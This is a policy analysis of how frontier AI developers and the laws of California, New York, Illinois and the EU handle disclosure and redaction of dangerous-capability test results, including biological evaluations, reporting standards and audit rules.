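Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set capability thresholds using AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or if it showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic committed to having stronger security and safeguards ready for such a model.

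OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI would rate models low, medium, high or critical in four categories, including one for cybersecurity and one for biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological threats. The company would release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would stop developing any model that still rated critical with them. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework set "critical capability levels", and the company aimed to test models each time their effective computing power had grown sixfold, so that staff would have some warning before a model reached one of those levels.

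All three companies had now published a rule, which OpenAI had not done for GPT-2. But the thresholds were described in words, and the companies still chose the tests and passing scores themselves, so a customer could not tell from the policy whether the next model would count as level 3.

Governments then asked more companies to do the same. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had brokered. The developers promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in France. They also promised to disclose publicly how they carried out the frameworks, except where this would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They would still share the more detailed information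 with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate".

The exception is broad. Like the official texts in the first section, it covers commercial sensitivity as well as danger. The wording leaves unclear whether a company must weigh the public benefit in both cases or only when protecting commercial information. On the second reading, any increase in risk, however small, justifies withholding information. The company applies the test itself and doesn't have to disclose that it has used the exception. Still, the second half of the clause established the useful principle that information too sensitive for the public should go to somebody else. Binding rules on redaction began in 2025.

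### The Forum's three tiers

The Seoul text did not specify which disclosures would increase risk. On March 18, 2025, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a way to decide this for biological tests, based on discussions among its member companies and outside experts. The scheme sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers, and developers share an item more widely only if they are highly confident that doing so will not create a hazard.

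| Tier | Who receives it | Items with a settled place | Items that may move with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question; scientific domain; general evaluation methods; methods of public benchmarks; profile of participants; results on public benchmarks; limitations | Models tested; example tasks; method of analysis; main findings |
| Trusted networks | Relevant agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | Detailed evaluation methods | Fully specified threat models; detailed analysis and interpretation; model enhancements |
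| Private | The developer and, where they need it, evaluators, deployers or government agencies | Training data; private datasets | Specific weaknesses in a model |

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score a model. A threat model describes who might attack, by what route and with what help from the AI. "Model enhancements", which most researchers call elicitation, are methods testers use to bring out a model's full ability, including giving it software tools, writing better prompts and training it further on the subject.

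Suppose a developer tests whether its model can troubleshoot virology experiments. Under the scheme, the public report would describe that purpose and give the score, a comparison with human participants if there were any, and a risk rating before and after safeguards. It would print one sample question with the name of the virus removed. Trusted researchers would also receive a detailed account of the attacker the test represents, unless the possible harm was too great for even them to see all of it. If testers had found a prompt that made the model give dangerous instructions, only people who could act on the finding would learn the prompt's wording.

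The Forum marks eight of the 18 items as dependent on the result. Its footnotes add two more by letting evaluators keep the branch of biology private and describe the participants only in general terms, depending on what they find. A developer can therefore reconsider ten items, more than half the scheme, after seeing the score.

Some of this flexibility is justified, because attackers could learn from a report which model is unusually helpful to them and poorly protected. If that model is already public, however, the Frontier Model Forum would name it, partly so that outside security experts can help fix the problem. The scheme also lets companies tell trusted networks that someone can exploit a model, as long as they don't reveal which model or how. But the companies that ran the tests make these judgements themselves, and the scheme is only guidance, which the Forum calls preliminary.

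### What an outside reader needs

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, started from the opposite end and asked what an outsider would need to judge a test. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The resulting standard, which they published in August 2025, has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks in a system card, a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The criteria fall into six groups:

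- **Relevance.** What ability the test measures, which threat it bears on, what score would rule that ability in or out, and a sample question with an answer.
- **Construction and grading.** The number and format of questions, who wrote the answers, and how people or software graded the responses.
- **Elicitation.** Which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were active, and how hard they tried to bring out its abilities.
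- **Performance.** Scores, the uncertainty around them, and results under other conditions.
- **Comparison.** How human experts did on the same test, or why nobody measured that and what the reader should use instead.
- **Interpretation.** The overall conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, a forecast for the coming months, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any serious disagreement among them.

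A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for including the stated minimum. Each item must appear in the report itself, even if an earlier paper already contains it, because readers shouldn't have to assemble the evidence themselves. The score measures only disclosure, so a company could receive full marks for fully describing a useless test.

Much of this overlaps with the Forum's public tier. Both call for a redacted sample question, human scores and a frank account of limitations. STREAM's last group also covers the time allowed before release and disagreement among staff, which the Forum's list omits. These details show how carefully a company made its decision without disclosing any biology.

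The two schemes also treat withheld material differently. Under STREAM, a developer can omit a sensitive detail without losing marks if it shows the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and includes that party's statement about it in the report. For readers who can't see the evidence, this statement is the main benefit of sharing it. The Forum would also share some details with trusted networks, but it doesn't ask their members to say publicly what they thought.

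The sharpest conflict is over elicitation. Experts disagree about publishing these methods, and the Frontier Model Forum offers a compromise in which the public would learn roughly how much effort testers made, for example in hours, and their general approach, such as giving the model tools. McCaslin and colleagues require more than that for even half a point. A report must briefly describe the prompts, explain how testers sampled the model's answers, and list any tools or supporting software. For full marks, it must also state resource limits and describe any data used for further training.

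The argument for publishing how testers prompted a model and what tools they gave it is that a low score means little without these details. Good prompts and tools can greatly improve a model's results, in some cases enough to rival a much larger model, so a company that made a weak effort could truthfully report that its model had failed a test for a dangerous capability. The risk is that a detailed account of methods that worked would also give instructions to people with access to the model, and nobody could stop someone who had downloaded the model from following them.

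These arguments mostly apply to different results. Readers most need the details when a company claims that its model lacks an ability, and in that case the methods have, by the company's own account, produced nothing dangerous. Publishing the methods is most dangerous when they succeed, but readers then have less reason to suspect that the testers didn't try hard enough. It would therefore make sense to publish detailed elicitation methods with claims of inability and to use an independent statement in other cases. However, disclosure would then depend on the result, which is itself a problem, and a method that failed on this year's model may work on the next.

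### How three system cards scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. It merged some alternative criteria, apparently including those for human and automated graders, leaving 23. Seven of these were not met by any report, even in part. Each of the other 16 was met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those were met in full by at least one report.

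Individual tests scored lower than that combined total. The best-reported test in the Gemini document met five of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in Anthropic's met 11 of 23. OpenAI's document met 11 of 20 for one test of laboratory protocols and eight of 22 for another set of biology questions. The missing items included sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a clear statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

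Some of the gaps had nothing to do with security. The Gemini report showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than earlier Gemini models on six biological and chemical tests, but it gave no human expert scores. Reed and colleagues added figures from papers that were already public and found that the model had beaten the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had faced a harder version of one of the six.

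The o3 report shows how a test's format can hide a difference between models. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version of a virology test with one correct answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, so this was hardly concealment. But readers needed a warning that the easier version might not distinguish the two models.

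Anthropic had a better security reason for one of its omissions, which was not printing any of the 33 questions in a private set on biological weapons. A question about weaponisation could plainly be dangerous to publish, but a redacted one would still have shown whether the model had to recall facts or work out a plan. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example with the names of the pathogen and the modification blacked out and each missing passage labelled with its approximate length, so the reader can see how demanding the question is but learns very little else.

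The scoring's three authors also helped to write STREAM, and only one person made the first assessment of the Gemini report, though the companies' safety teams saw the assessments and could object before publication. The reports came out before the standard existed, so the scores show normal practice at the time and can't show that anyone ignored the standard. If anything, the sample makes the industry look more open than it is, because the companies chosen already disclosed a lot.

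### What a redaction gives away

As the first section explained, the Forum allows a developer to publish less once a model has crossed a threshold. Readers who know this can treat a gap in the report as evidence that the model has crossed one. The more often developers leave the same gap for models that haven't crossed a threshold, the weaker that evidence is.

Take some invented numbers. Suppose that 20% of models cross a threshold. Developers redact the results in 95% of those cases, and in 10% of the others for unrelated reasons, such as protecting a private set of questions. For 1,000 models, the count looks like this:

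| | Redacted | Not redacted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed the threshold | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Did not cross | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

Of the 270 reports with redactions, 190 concern models that crossed the threshold, so finding a redaction raises the chance of a crossing from 20% to about 70%. A report without redactions lowers it to 1.4%, since only ten of the other 730 models crossed.

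The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds of a crossing after seeing a redaction = odds before × (rate of redaction after a crossing ÷ rate of redaction otherwise)

Suppose 20% of reports involve a threshold crossing, and developers redact 95% of those reports and 10% of the harmless ones. A redacted report then has about a 70% chance of involving a crossing. If developers redacted half of the harmless reports, that chance would be only 32%. If they redacted both kinds at the same rate, whether 95% or 5%, it would stay at 20%. American intelligence agencies have relied on this principle since the 1970s when they refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. The refusal protects an agency only if it gives the same answer when it has no such record.

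Developers need not hide that a model has crossed a threshold. The Forum would generally have them publish the overall risk level, and after that a redaction reveals nothing more about whether the model crossed it. A change in safeguards usually reveals the crossing anyway. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected users in 2026 sent a similar signal. The public needs to know about such decisions, so it would be a mistake to design a report to conceal them.

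But a redaction can also reveal details that the risk level does not. If a report has sections on bacteria, viruses and toxins, and only the section on viruses is blank, an attacker learns where to concentrate. The Forum's footnote about keeping the branch of biology private could also give information away if a developer follows it only after a worrying result. If a company names the branch in nine reports and omits it from the tenth, readers may suspect that the tenth model had such a result.

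Under a fixed format, the developer decides what the public report will contain before anyone runs the test. For each item, the developer asks whether publishing the result would be safe even if it were as bad as it could plausibly be. Every report includes the items that pass and omits the rest, which an independent party checks each time. Deciding in advance saves staff from arguing about what to cut when a release date is close and they already know which results are embarrassing.

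Always withholding the results would also hide harmless information. In the example, it would raise the number of redacted reports from 270 to 1,000, and 720 of the 730 additional redactions would cover models that had not crossed the threshold. Some of the experts the Frontier Model Forum cites say that claims that a model lacks a capability deserve the most openness. Always publishing would expose the 190 dangerous results that developers now withhold. Neither rule works well for a whole report, so the choice has to be made item by item. Every report could include human expert scores, for instance, but should omit any working method for getting past safeguards.

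A fixed format also can't cover every case. If a test reveals a danger nobody had thought of, the developer will need an exception, which readers will notice. The developer could also put items that might embarrass it on the permanent list of withheld items, where readers would have no particular reason to notice them, so an independent reviewer would have to check both the list and the material it covers. Even so, a fixed format seems the better default for details that could guide an attacker, while the decision and the overall risk level should be public whatever the result.

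### A laboratory trial in public

Uplift studies measure directly whether people can do something dangerous with a model's help, so they look like the hardest biological tests to publish. The Frontier Model Forum would share their detailed methods only within trusted networks or keep them entirely private, but a trial it helped fund suggests that these restrictions are often unnecessary.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen dangerous requests. The other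 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

The researchers set five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing virus particles and measuring a quantity of RNA. Participants had some choice of tasks, but they had to grow cells successfully before trying to produce a virus. Staff gave them a goal for each task but no protocol, and they chose their materials from a list that included useless ones. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

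The main measure was success at all three central tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, which was not a significant difference. In cell culture alone, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more of its members completing 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

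A headline reporting "no significant difference" would be misleading without the limits that Hong and colleagues published alongside the result. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that they calculated the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI slightly reducing success, having no effect or considerably increasing it. Hong and colleagues also tested models from mid-2025 on separate tasks, and they warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

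None of this gives an attacker a recipe, mainly because the team chose harmless stand-ins. They used a virus that doesn't cause disease and a safe laboratory strain of bacteria, and they chose unrelated materials for the tasks so that together they didn't form one dangerous procedure. The team could therefore publish the success criteria for each task, the models used, the statistical plan and the analysis code. An advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publication and approved it. The Forum had a representative on that board.

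A harmless stand-in virus may be easier or harder to make than a dangerous one, and nobody can safely check. Stand-ins also don't help with every kind of study. McCaslin and colleagues point to a controlled trial in Anthropic's Claude 4 report that measured help with acquiring and planning biological weapons. Participants' plans in such a trial may be dangerous, so the company would have to withhold them. It could still publish the number of participants, their experience, how long they had, how the graders worked and how large an effect the trial could have missed.

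The trial by Hong and colleagues was a fairly easy case for its advisory board because the main result was reassuring. If AI had tripled the success rate, the same board might have asked for cuts or delayed the paper. If boards release reassuring trials and hold back alarming ones, the published record will make AI look less dangerous than it is. A partial remedy from medicine, which this team also used, is to register the design and the main measure before the trial begins. If the registration is public from the start, outsiders will at least notice when a result never appears.

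## Laws and company policies on redaction, 2025 to 2026

In September 2025 California became the first American state to require large AI developers to publish safety information and explain what they remove from it. The law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building (SB 53)*. New York and Illinois have since copied its redaction rule almost word for word. In the European Union, by contrast, a regulator receives nearly everything and the public receives a summary.

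### What California makes public

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, reviews test results before a release and uses outside assessors. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it.

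Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new model, either before or when they deploy it. The basic report contains little more than the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps they took under the framework. They can meet the requirement with a system card that contains all this information.

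The definition of "deploy" determines which access decisions leave a public record. Giving a model to a few selected customers for their own use counts as deployment, but giving it to an outside group mainly for testing does not. A developer must therefore publish a transparency report for a restricted release, but it doesn't have to disclose who received access or why it turned anyone down. A model that the company keeps entirely to itself requires no transparency report. Instead, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. The public cannot use a records request to obtain these summaries or the reports of critical safety incidents that developers normally have to send the office within 15 days.

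SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also limits what the public learns. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The definition includes expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon, and cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". On a plain reading, that leaves out a model that finds software flaws for a human hacker who directs the attack. Developers often publish tests of this ability anyway, but a company could argue that the law doesn't require it to.

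### How a Californian redaction works

A developer may redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer itself judges whether a redaction is necessary and needs no approval before publication.

Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a document must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version. It would help readers if the company stated that it had removed, for public safety, about 200 words on the prompts used in a virology test, rather than listing trade secrets, security and safety together at the front of the document. The law doesn't specify how much detail is enough, and it requires an explanation only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". That limit is reasonable because naming the virus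 could defeat the purpose of the redaction, but it also lets a company give very little explanation for the redactions that readers would most like to understand.

SB 53 requires the company to keep the unredacted information for five years, but not to show it to the state. The Attorney General could presumably demand it in an investigation or a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to start one.

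Under SB 53, a large developer can withhold a result more easily by leaving it out of a summary than by redacting it. The law requires only summaries of risk assessments, so a company that writes a 40-page internal assessment and publishes two paragraphs about it has arguably redacted nothing and has nothing to explain. The duty to explain redactions works better for the framework, which the company has to publish as a document in its own right. For test results, the duty applies mainly to companies that publish more than the minimum and then black some of it out.

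Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, and only from a large developer. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold. The grounds include failing to publish a compliant document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and breaking the company's own framework. They do not name unjustified redaction, so the Attorney General would have to argue that the redaction made the document non-compliant or that the stated justification was misleading. The company could answer that it had acted reasonably and in good faith. It is also unclear whether ten unjustified redactions in one report would count as one violation or ten, and whether destroying the unredacted text early would bring any penalty.

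Lawmakers had considered ways to let someone outside the company see redacted material. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol for as long as the model was available, plus five years. The bill's digest, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, also describes a duty to give the Attorney General access to the unredacted text. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* explains that these would have started only in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final version of SB 53 requires neither the audits nor Attorney General access to unredacted text.

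### New York keeps the rule and adds a regulator

The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) let the Attorney General read the unredacted safety protocol while the public saw a redacted one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), removes the Attorney General's right to the full text and adopts California's grounds for redaction, its duty to explain redactions and its five-year retention period. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

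Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports required by California and New York as identical, but the laws' wording differs slightly in a way that could matter in a dispute. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. A company that blacks out the passing score for a biological test, or never writes it down, would find the New York version harder to satisfy.

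The more important difference is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The office can write regulations, and the act lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. One example in the act is making developers send it their frameworks. The office could plausibly use this power to ask for unredacted copies or set a standard form for explaining redactions, though a company might argue that the legislature deliberately left out access to unredacted copies. Penalties rise to $3 million for violations after the first.

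### What an Illinois auditor sees

Illinois came closest to solving the problem. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as the first American law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audit requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, two years before the one in California's abandoned draft would have.

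The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. To protect that material, the developer may require the auditor to read it on company premises, and may forbid copying or restrict note-taking. These conditions resemble those of a secure reading room, which the American government failed to set up in time for the H5N1 papers. They make leaks less likely, but also make it harder for an auditor to compare a passage with last year's version or ask a specialist elsewhere for help.

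The auditor then writes a report that covers:

- whether the developer substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and redactions;
- any material departures from those rules, the reasons for them, and recommendations;
- the developer's internal controls, including the senior staff responsible for them;
- the people who carried out the audit and any conflicts of interest;
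- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed.

Because the auditor checks compliance with the redaction rule, among others, they should be able to decide whether a redaction was necessary and whether the developer described it honestly. The list of names and conflicts also addresses critics' complaint that the government kept reviewers anonymous in the federal reviews of virus research. But the audit covers compliance, so an auditor could find that the company fully followed its framework without deciding whether the framework's thresholds were sensible or its biological tests were good.

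The developer has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a copy of the auditor's report "with appropriate redactions", and it sends the same redacted copy to the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If either asks for access to the report, the developer may still provide a redacted version. The act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests. Its drafters therefore seem to have expected officials to obtain one occasionally, but no clause entitles officials to it.

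An auditor who thinks a company has used a claim of public safety to hide an embarrassing result will say so in the report, but the company then decides which parts of the report to redact. It must have a permitted ground for a redaction and explain it, and removing plain criticism would be hard to justify. The following year's audit might also reveal the removal. Still, a rule that developers can never redact the auditor's conclusion about their redactions would have been simple to include, since that conclusion need not contain technical detail.

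The auditor's independence is also limited. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, so a firm that hopes for next year's contract has some reason to be lenient, a pressure financial auditors have long faced too.

### The European arrangement

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. In July 2025 the EU issued a code of practice that explains how companies can meet those duties. The European Commission says the code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only a small number of providers. Following the code is optional, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says providers may show compliance in other ways. Anthropic, OpenAI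 and Google signed the code, while Meta declined.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has signatories write a full Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor of general-purpose AI models. The report includes a detailed justification for accepting the model's risks, the safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. It also describes how the company decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision. The AI Office receives all evaluation results that bear on systemic risk, human scores where they apply, and an explanation of how testers built and scored each test and elicited the model's capabilities.

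Unlike under any of the American laws, the company must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of what testers gave the model and what it produced for each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. If the company picked the samples itself, it could choose five failures from a test in which the model usually succeeded. Officials who read the samples can also notice when a model failed only because a software tool crashed, which they could not tell from the score alone.

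The company must provide the Model Report without redactions unless national security law requires them. At this stage, it cannot redact material because it is commercially confidential or because the findings are dangerous. The AI Office can therefore see much of what a Californian company could withhold from everyone. But this leaves one office holding frank accounts of the most dangerous abilities of several leading models, which makes it an attractive target for spies. The code allows companies to send reports through a secure channel that the office specifies, but this protects the reports only during delivery.

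The deadline for the report is also less strict than the requirements for its contents. A company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it puts the model on the market, but the office need not approve the model first. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as the company promptly provides an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. Customers could therefore be using a model for three weeks before any official has read its test results.

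Companies must update the report when something seriously undermines their reasons for accepting the risk, such as a new tool that makes the model more capable. For their most capable models, they must generally send the AI Office an update every six months.

The public version contains much less detail, and a signatory has to publish it only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It is a summary with high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The company can remove anything whose disclosure would weaken those safeguards, along with sensitive commercial information, a broader term than "trade secrets". The code, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, doesn't require the company to mark what it removed or explain why. It also doesn't specify who decides whether a summary is necessary. In practice the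 company probably decides, at least until the AI Office objects.

A company doesn't need to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The exemption saves companies from writing a new report for every minor variant. The company has to justify using the exemption in the full report, so the AI Office can challenge it. But if no summary appears, outside readers can't tell whether the company used the exemption, thought a summary unnecessary or failed to write one.

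### The four regimes compared

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the public doesn't see | Developer | Developer | Developer, including for the audit report | Developer |
| Must the developer explain a redaction? | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Same as California | Same as California | No |
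| Who is entitled to the full text | Nobody | Nobody, unless the new office requires it | The annual auditor | The AI Office |
| How long the developer keeps it | Five years | Five years | Five years; for the audit report, while the model is deployed plus five years | Supporting documents for at least ten years after the model goes on the market |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

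The European fine applies to companies that break the AI Act or give the Commission incorrect or misleading information. The code itself carries no penalties.

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into a company's network without human direction, and that the successful prompts would probably still work after release. In California, the public would get a summary of the result and the safeguards. The prompts would stay private, and officials would not automatically learn more than the public. In the EU, officials would get the test score, an account of how testers elicited the ability, and several transcripts. In Illinois, an auditor could check the unredacted versions of the published documents, perhaps in a locked room, and then tell the public whether the company had followed its own rules.

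None of the four requires a developer to publish a full explanation of why it released a model on particular terms. California requires the results of risk assessments and a description of other steps taken under the framework. The EU requires the reasoning itself, but only in the report to the AI Office. A hospital that a company excluded from a restricted release would learn little from these documents about why it was excluded.

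### What the companies promise

Companies sometimes commit in their policies to giving reasons that the laws do not require. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI is to disclose the scope of its testing and its reasoning for each major deployment. For models above its "high" threshold, it is also to describe the safeguards. It may redact or summarise these disclosures where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety.

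The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework focuses on informing governments. If a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities. This may include test results and plans for safeguards, subject to confidentiality and concerns about proprietary information. Neither policy appoints an outsider to check what the company leaves out of its public reports.

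Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026. It introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. They explain how the company's models, the threats they might pose and its safeguards relate to one another, and assess the overall risk. Anthropic may redact the public version, for example to protect information that could help someone cause serious harm.

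The policy requires outside review in some circumstances. The reviewers are meant to know AI safety research well and have no major conflicts of interest. They receive an unredacted or minimally redacted report and publish their assessment of Anthropic's reasoning. When Anthropic adopted the policy, it thought its existing models didn't yet require such a review, but it had already run trials of the process. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models.

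This is close to the independent statement that STREAM calls for when a developer withholds a sensitive detail. Such a statement is most useful if it addresses the redactions directly. A reviewer may agree that the overall risk is low but still think the company redacted too much, and a reader who sees only the first conclusion might assume the redactions were fine. Whenever a reviewer has seen a "minimally redacted" version, they should also state what the company withheld from them.

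The state laws could make some of these promises enforceable, because a large developer can be penalised for breaking its own published framework. This depends on which document contains the promise. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework. California's penalty may well not cover a commitment to outside review that appears only in the voluntary policy. Companies have an incentive to leave such commitments out of the statutory framework, because a framework that promises less is harder to breach. Anthropic can still be criticised for breaking a voluntary promise, and a false public statement about how it manages catastrophic risk could itself violate the law.

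### Compliance and enforcement in 2026

The first prominent dispute over SB 53 concerned safeguards. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company was treating as "high" in cyber ability. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required protections against misaligned behaviour for such a model, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI denied any violation, saying that those protections were necessary only if a model with high cyber ability could also act autonomously over long periods, and that the wording of its framework was ambiguous.

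The allegation shows how outsiders can use a published rule, though it doesn't show that OpenAI broke the law. The Midas Project could compare the framework with the system card because OpenAI had published both, and the argument was then about what one passage meant. If OpenAI had blacked out that passage, the group could not have made the comparison. Publishing a rule can also expose ambiguities for the company to fix, without helping anyone carry out an attack.

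Official evidence will take longer to arrive, and little of it will be about redactions. California's Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General must produce annual reports starting January 1, 2027. The office's reports will give anonymised totals for safety incidents, and the Attorney General's will give them for reports by employees. New York's equivalent duty begins on January 1, 2028, and Illinois must produce its first report by January 1, 2029. None of the three states requires an official to count redactions, record the grounds for them or publish how often anyone challenged one.

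The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The absence of fines before then is therefore not evidence that companies complied. The Commission's enforcement powers include requesting information, obtaining access to a model and ordering a recall.

### Whether trade secrets can swallow the duty

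Critics who consider the grounds for redaction too broad have their strongest case against the trade secret ground. American law generally protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, if its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A private set of test questions or a method of training a model to refuse dangerous requests can easily qualify. Even a record of failure can qualify, because it saves a rival from repeating the mistake. An AI company could plausibly claim that much of what it knows about its own models is a trade secret.

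SB 53 and the state laws that copy it don't require a company to weigh its trade secrets against the public's interest in disclosure, though even the loosely worded Seoul commitments mentioned the benefit to society. The state laws limit redactions mainly by requiring that they be "necessary". A company can remove the description of a training method to protect it, but would struggle to show that it also had to remove the model's test score or the fact that a safeguard failed. How much this requirement restrains companies depends on whether anyone asks them to justify their redactions.

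The usual reply is that abuse can be discovered because companies must explain their redactions and keep the unredacted text. This reply has some merit. Readers can compare explanations across companies and years, and a company that claims a trade secret in a type of result that all its rivals publish will look odd. If the Attorney General investigates, the unredacted text will still exist. A misleading explanation might also be a separate violation, so a company that invents a reason takes a second risk.

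Employees can also expose abuse. SB 53 forbids a developer to stop certain employees from reporting a violation to the Attorney General, or to retaliate if they do. It covers those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, who are among the people most likely to know what was redacted. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger. An engineer outside those roles has less protection under SB 53, though California's general whistleblower law may still help.

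But discovery requires someone to look, and most redactions will give people little reason to. In all three states, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, so members of the public can't. The reply is fairly convincing for gross abuse, where an employee comes forward or the explanation is absurd. It is much weaker for routine redactions that a cautious lawyer adds because they have no downside for the company, and over several years these could remove more from the public record than a few deliberate cover-ups. The Illinois audit handles this better, because an auditor has to read the full documents every year whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

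In Europe, companies cannot cite trade secrets to keep information from the regulator, which avoids most of this argument. But the public gets no explanation of what is missing and has to trust that the AI Office has the time and expertise to read what it receives. California requires companies to explain their redactions, though an official may never have compared the explanation with the full text. If Europe also required explanations, companies would have little extra work, because they already have to separate the public summary from the full report.

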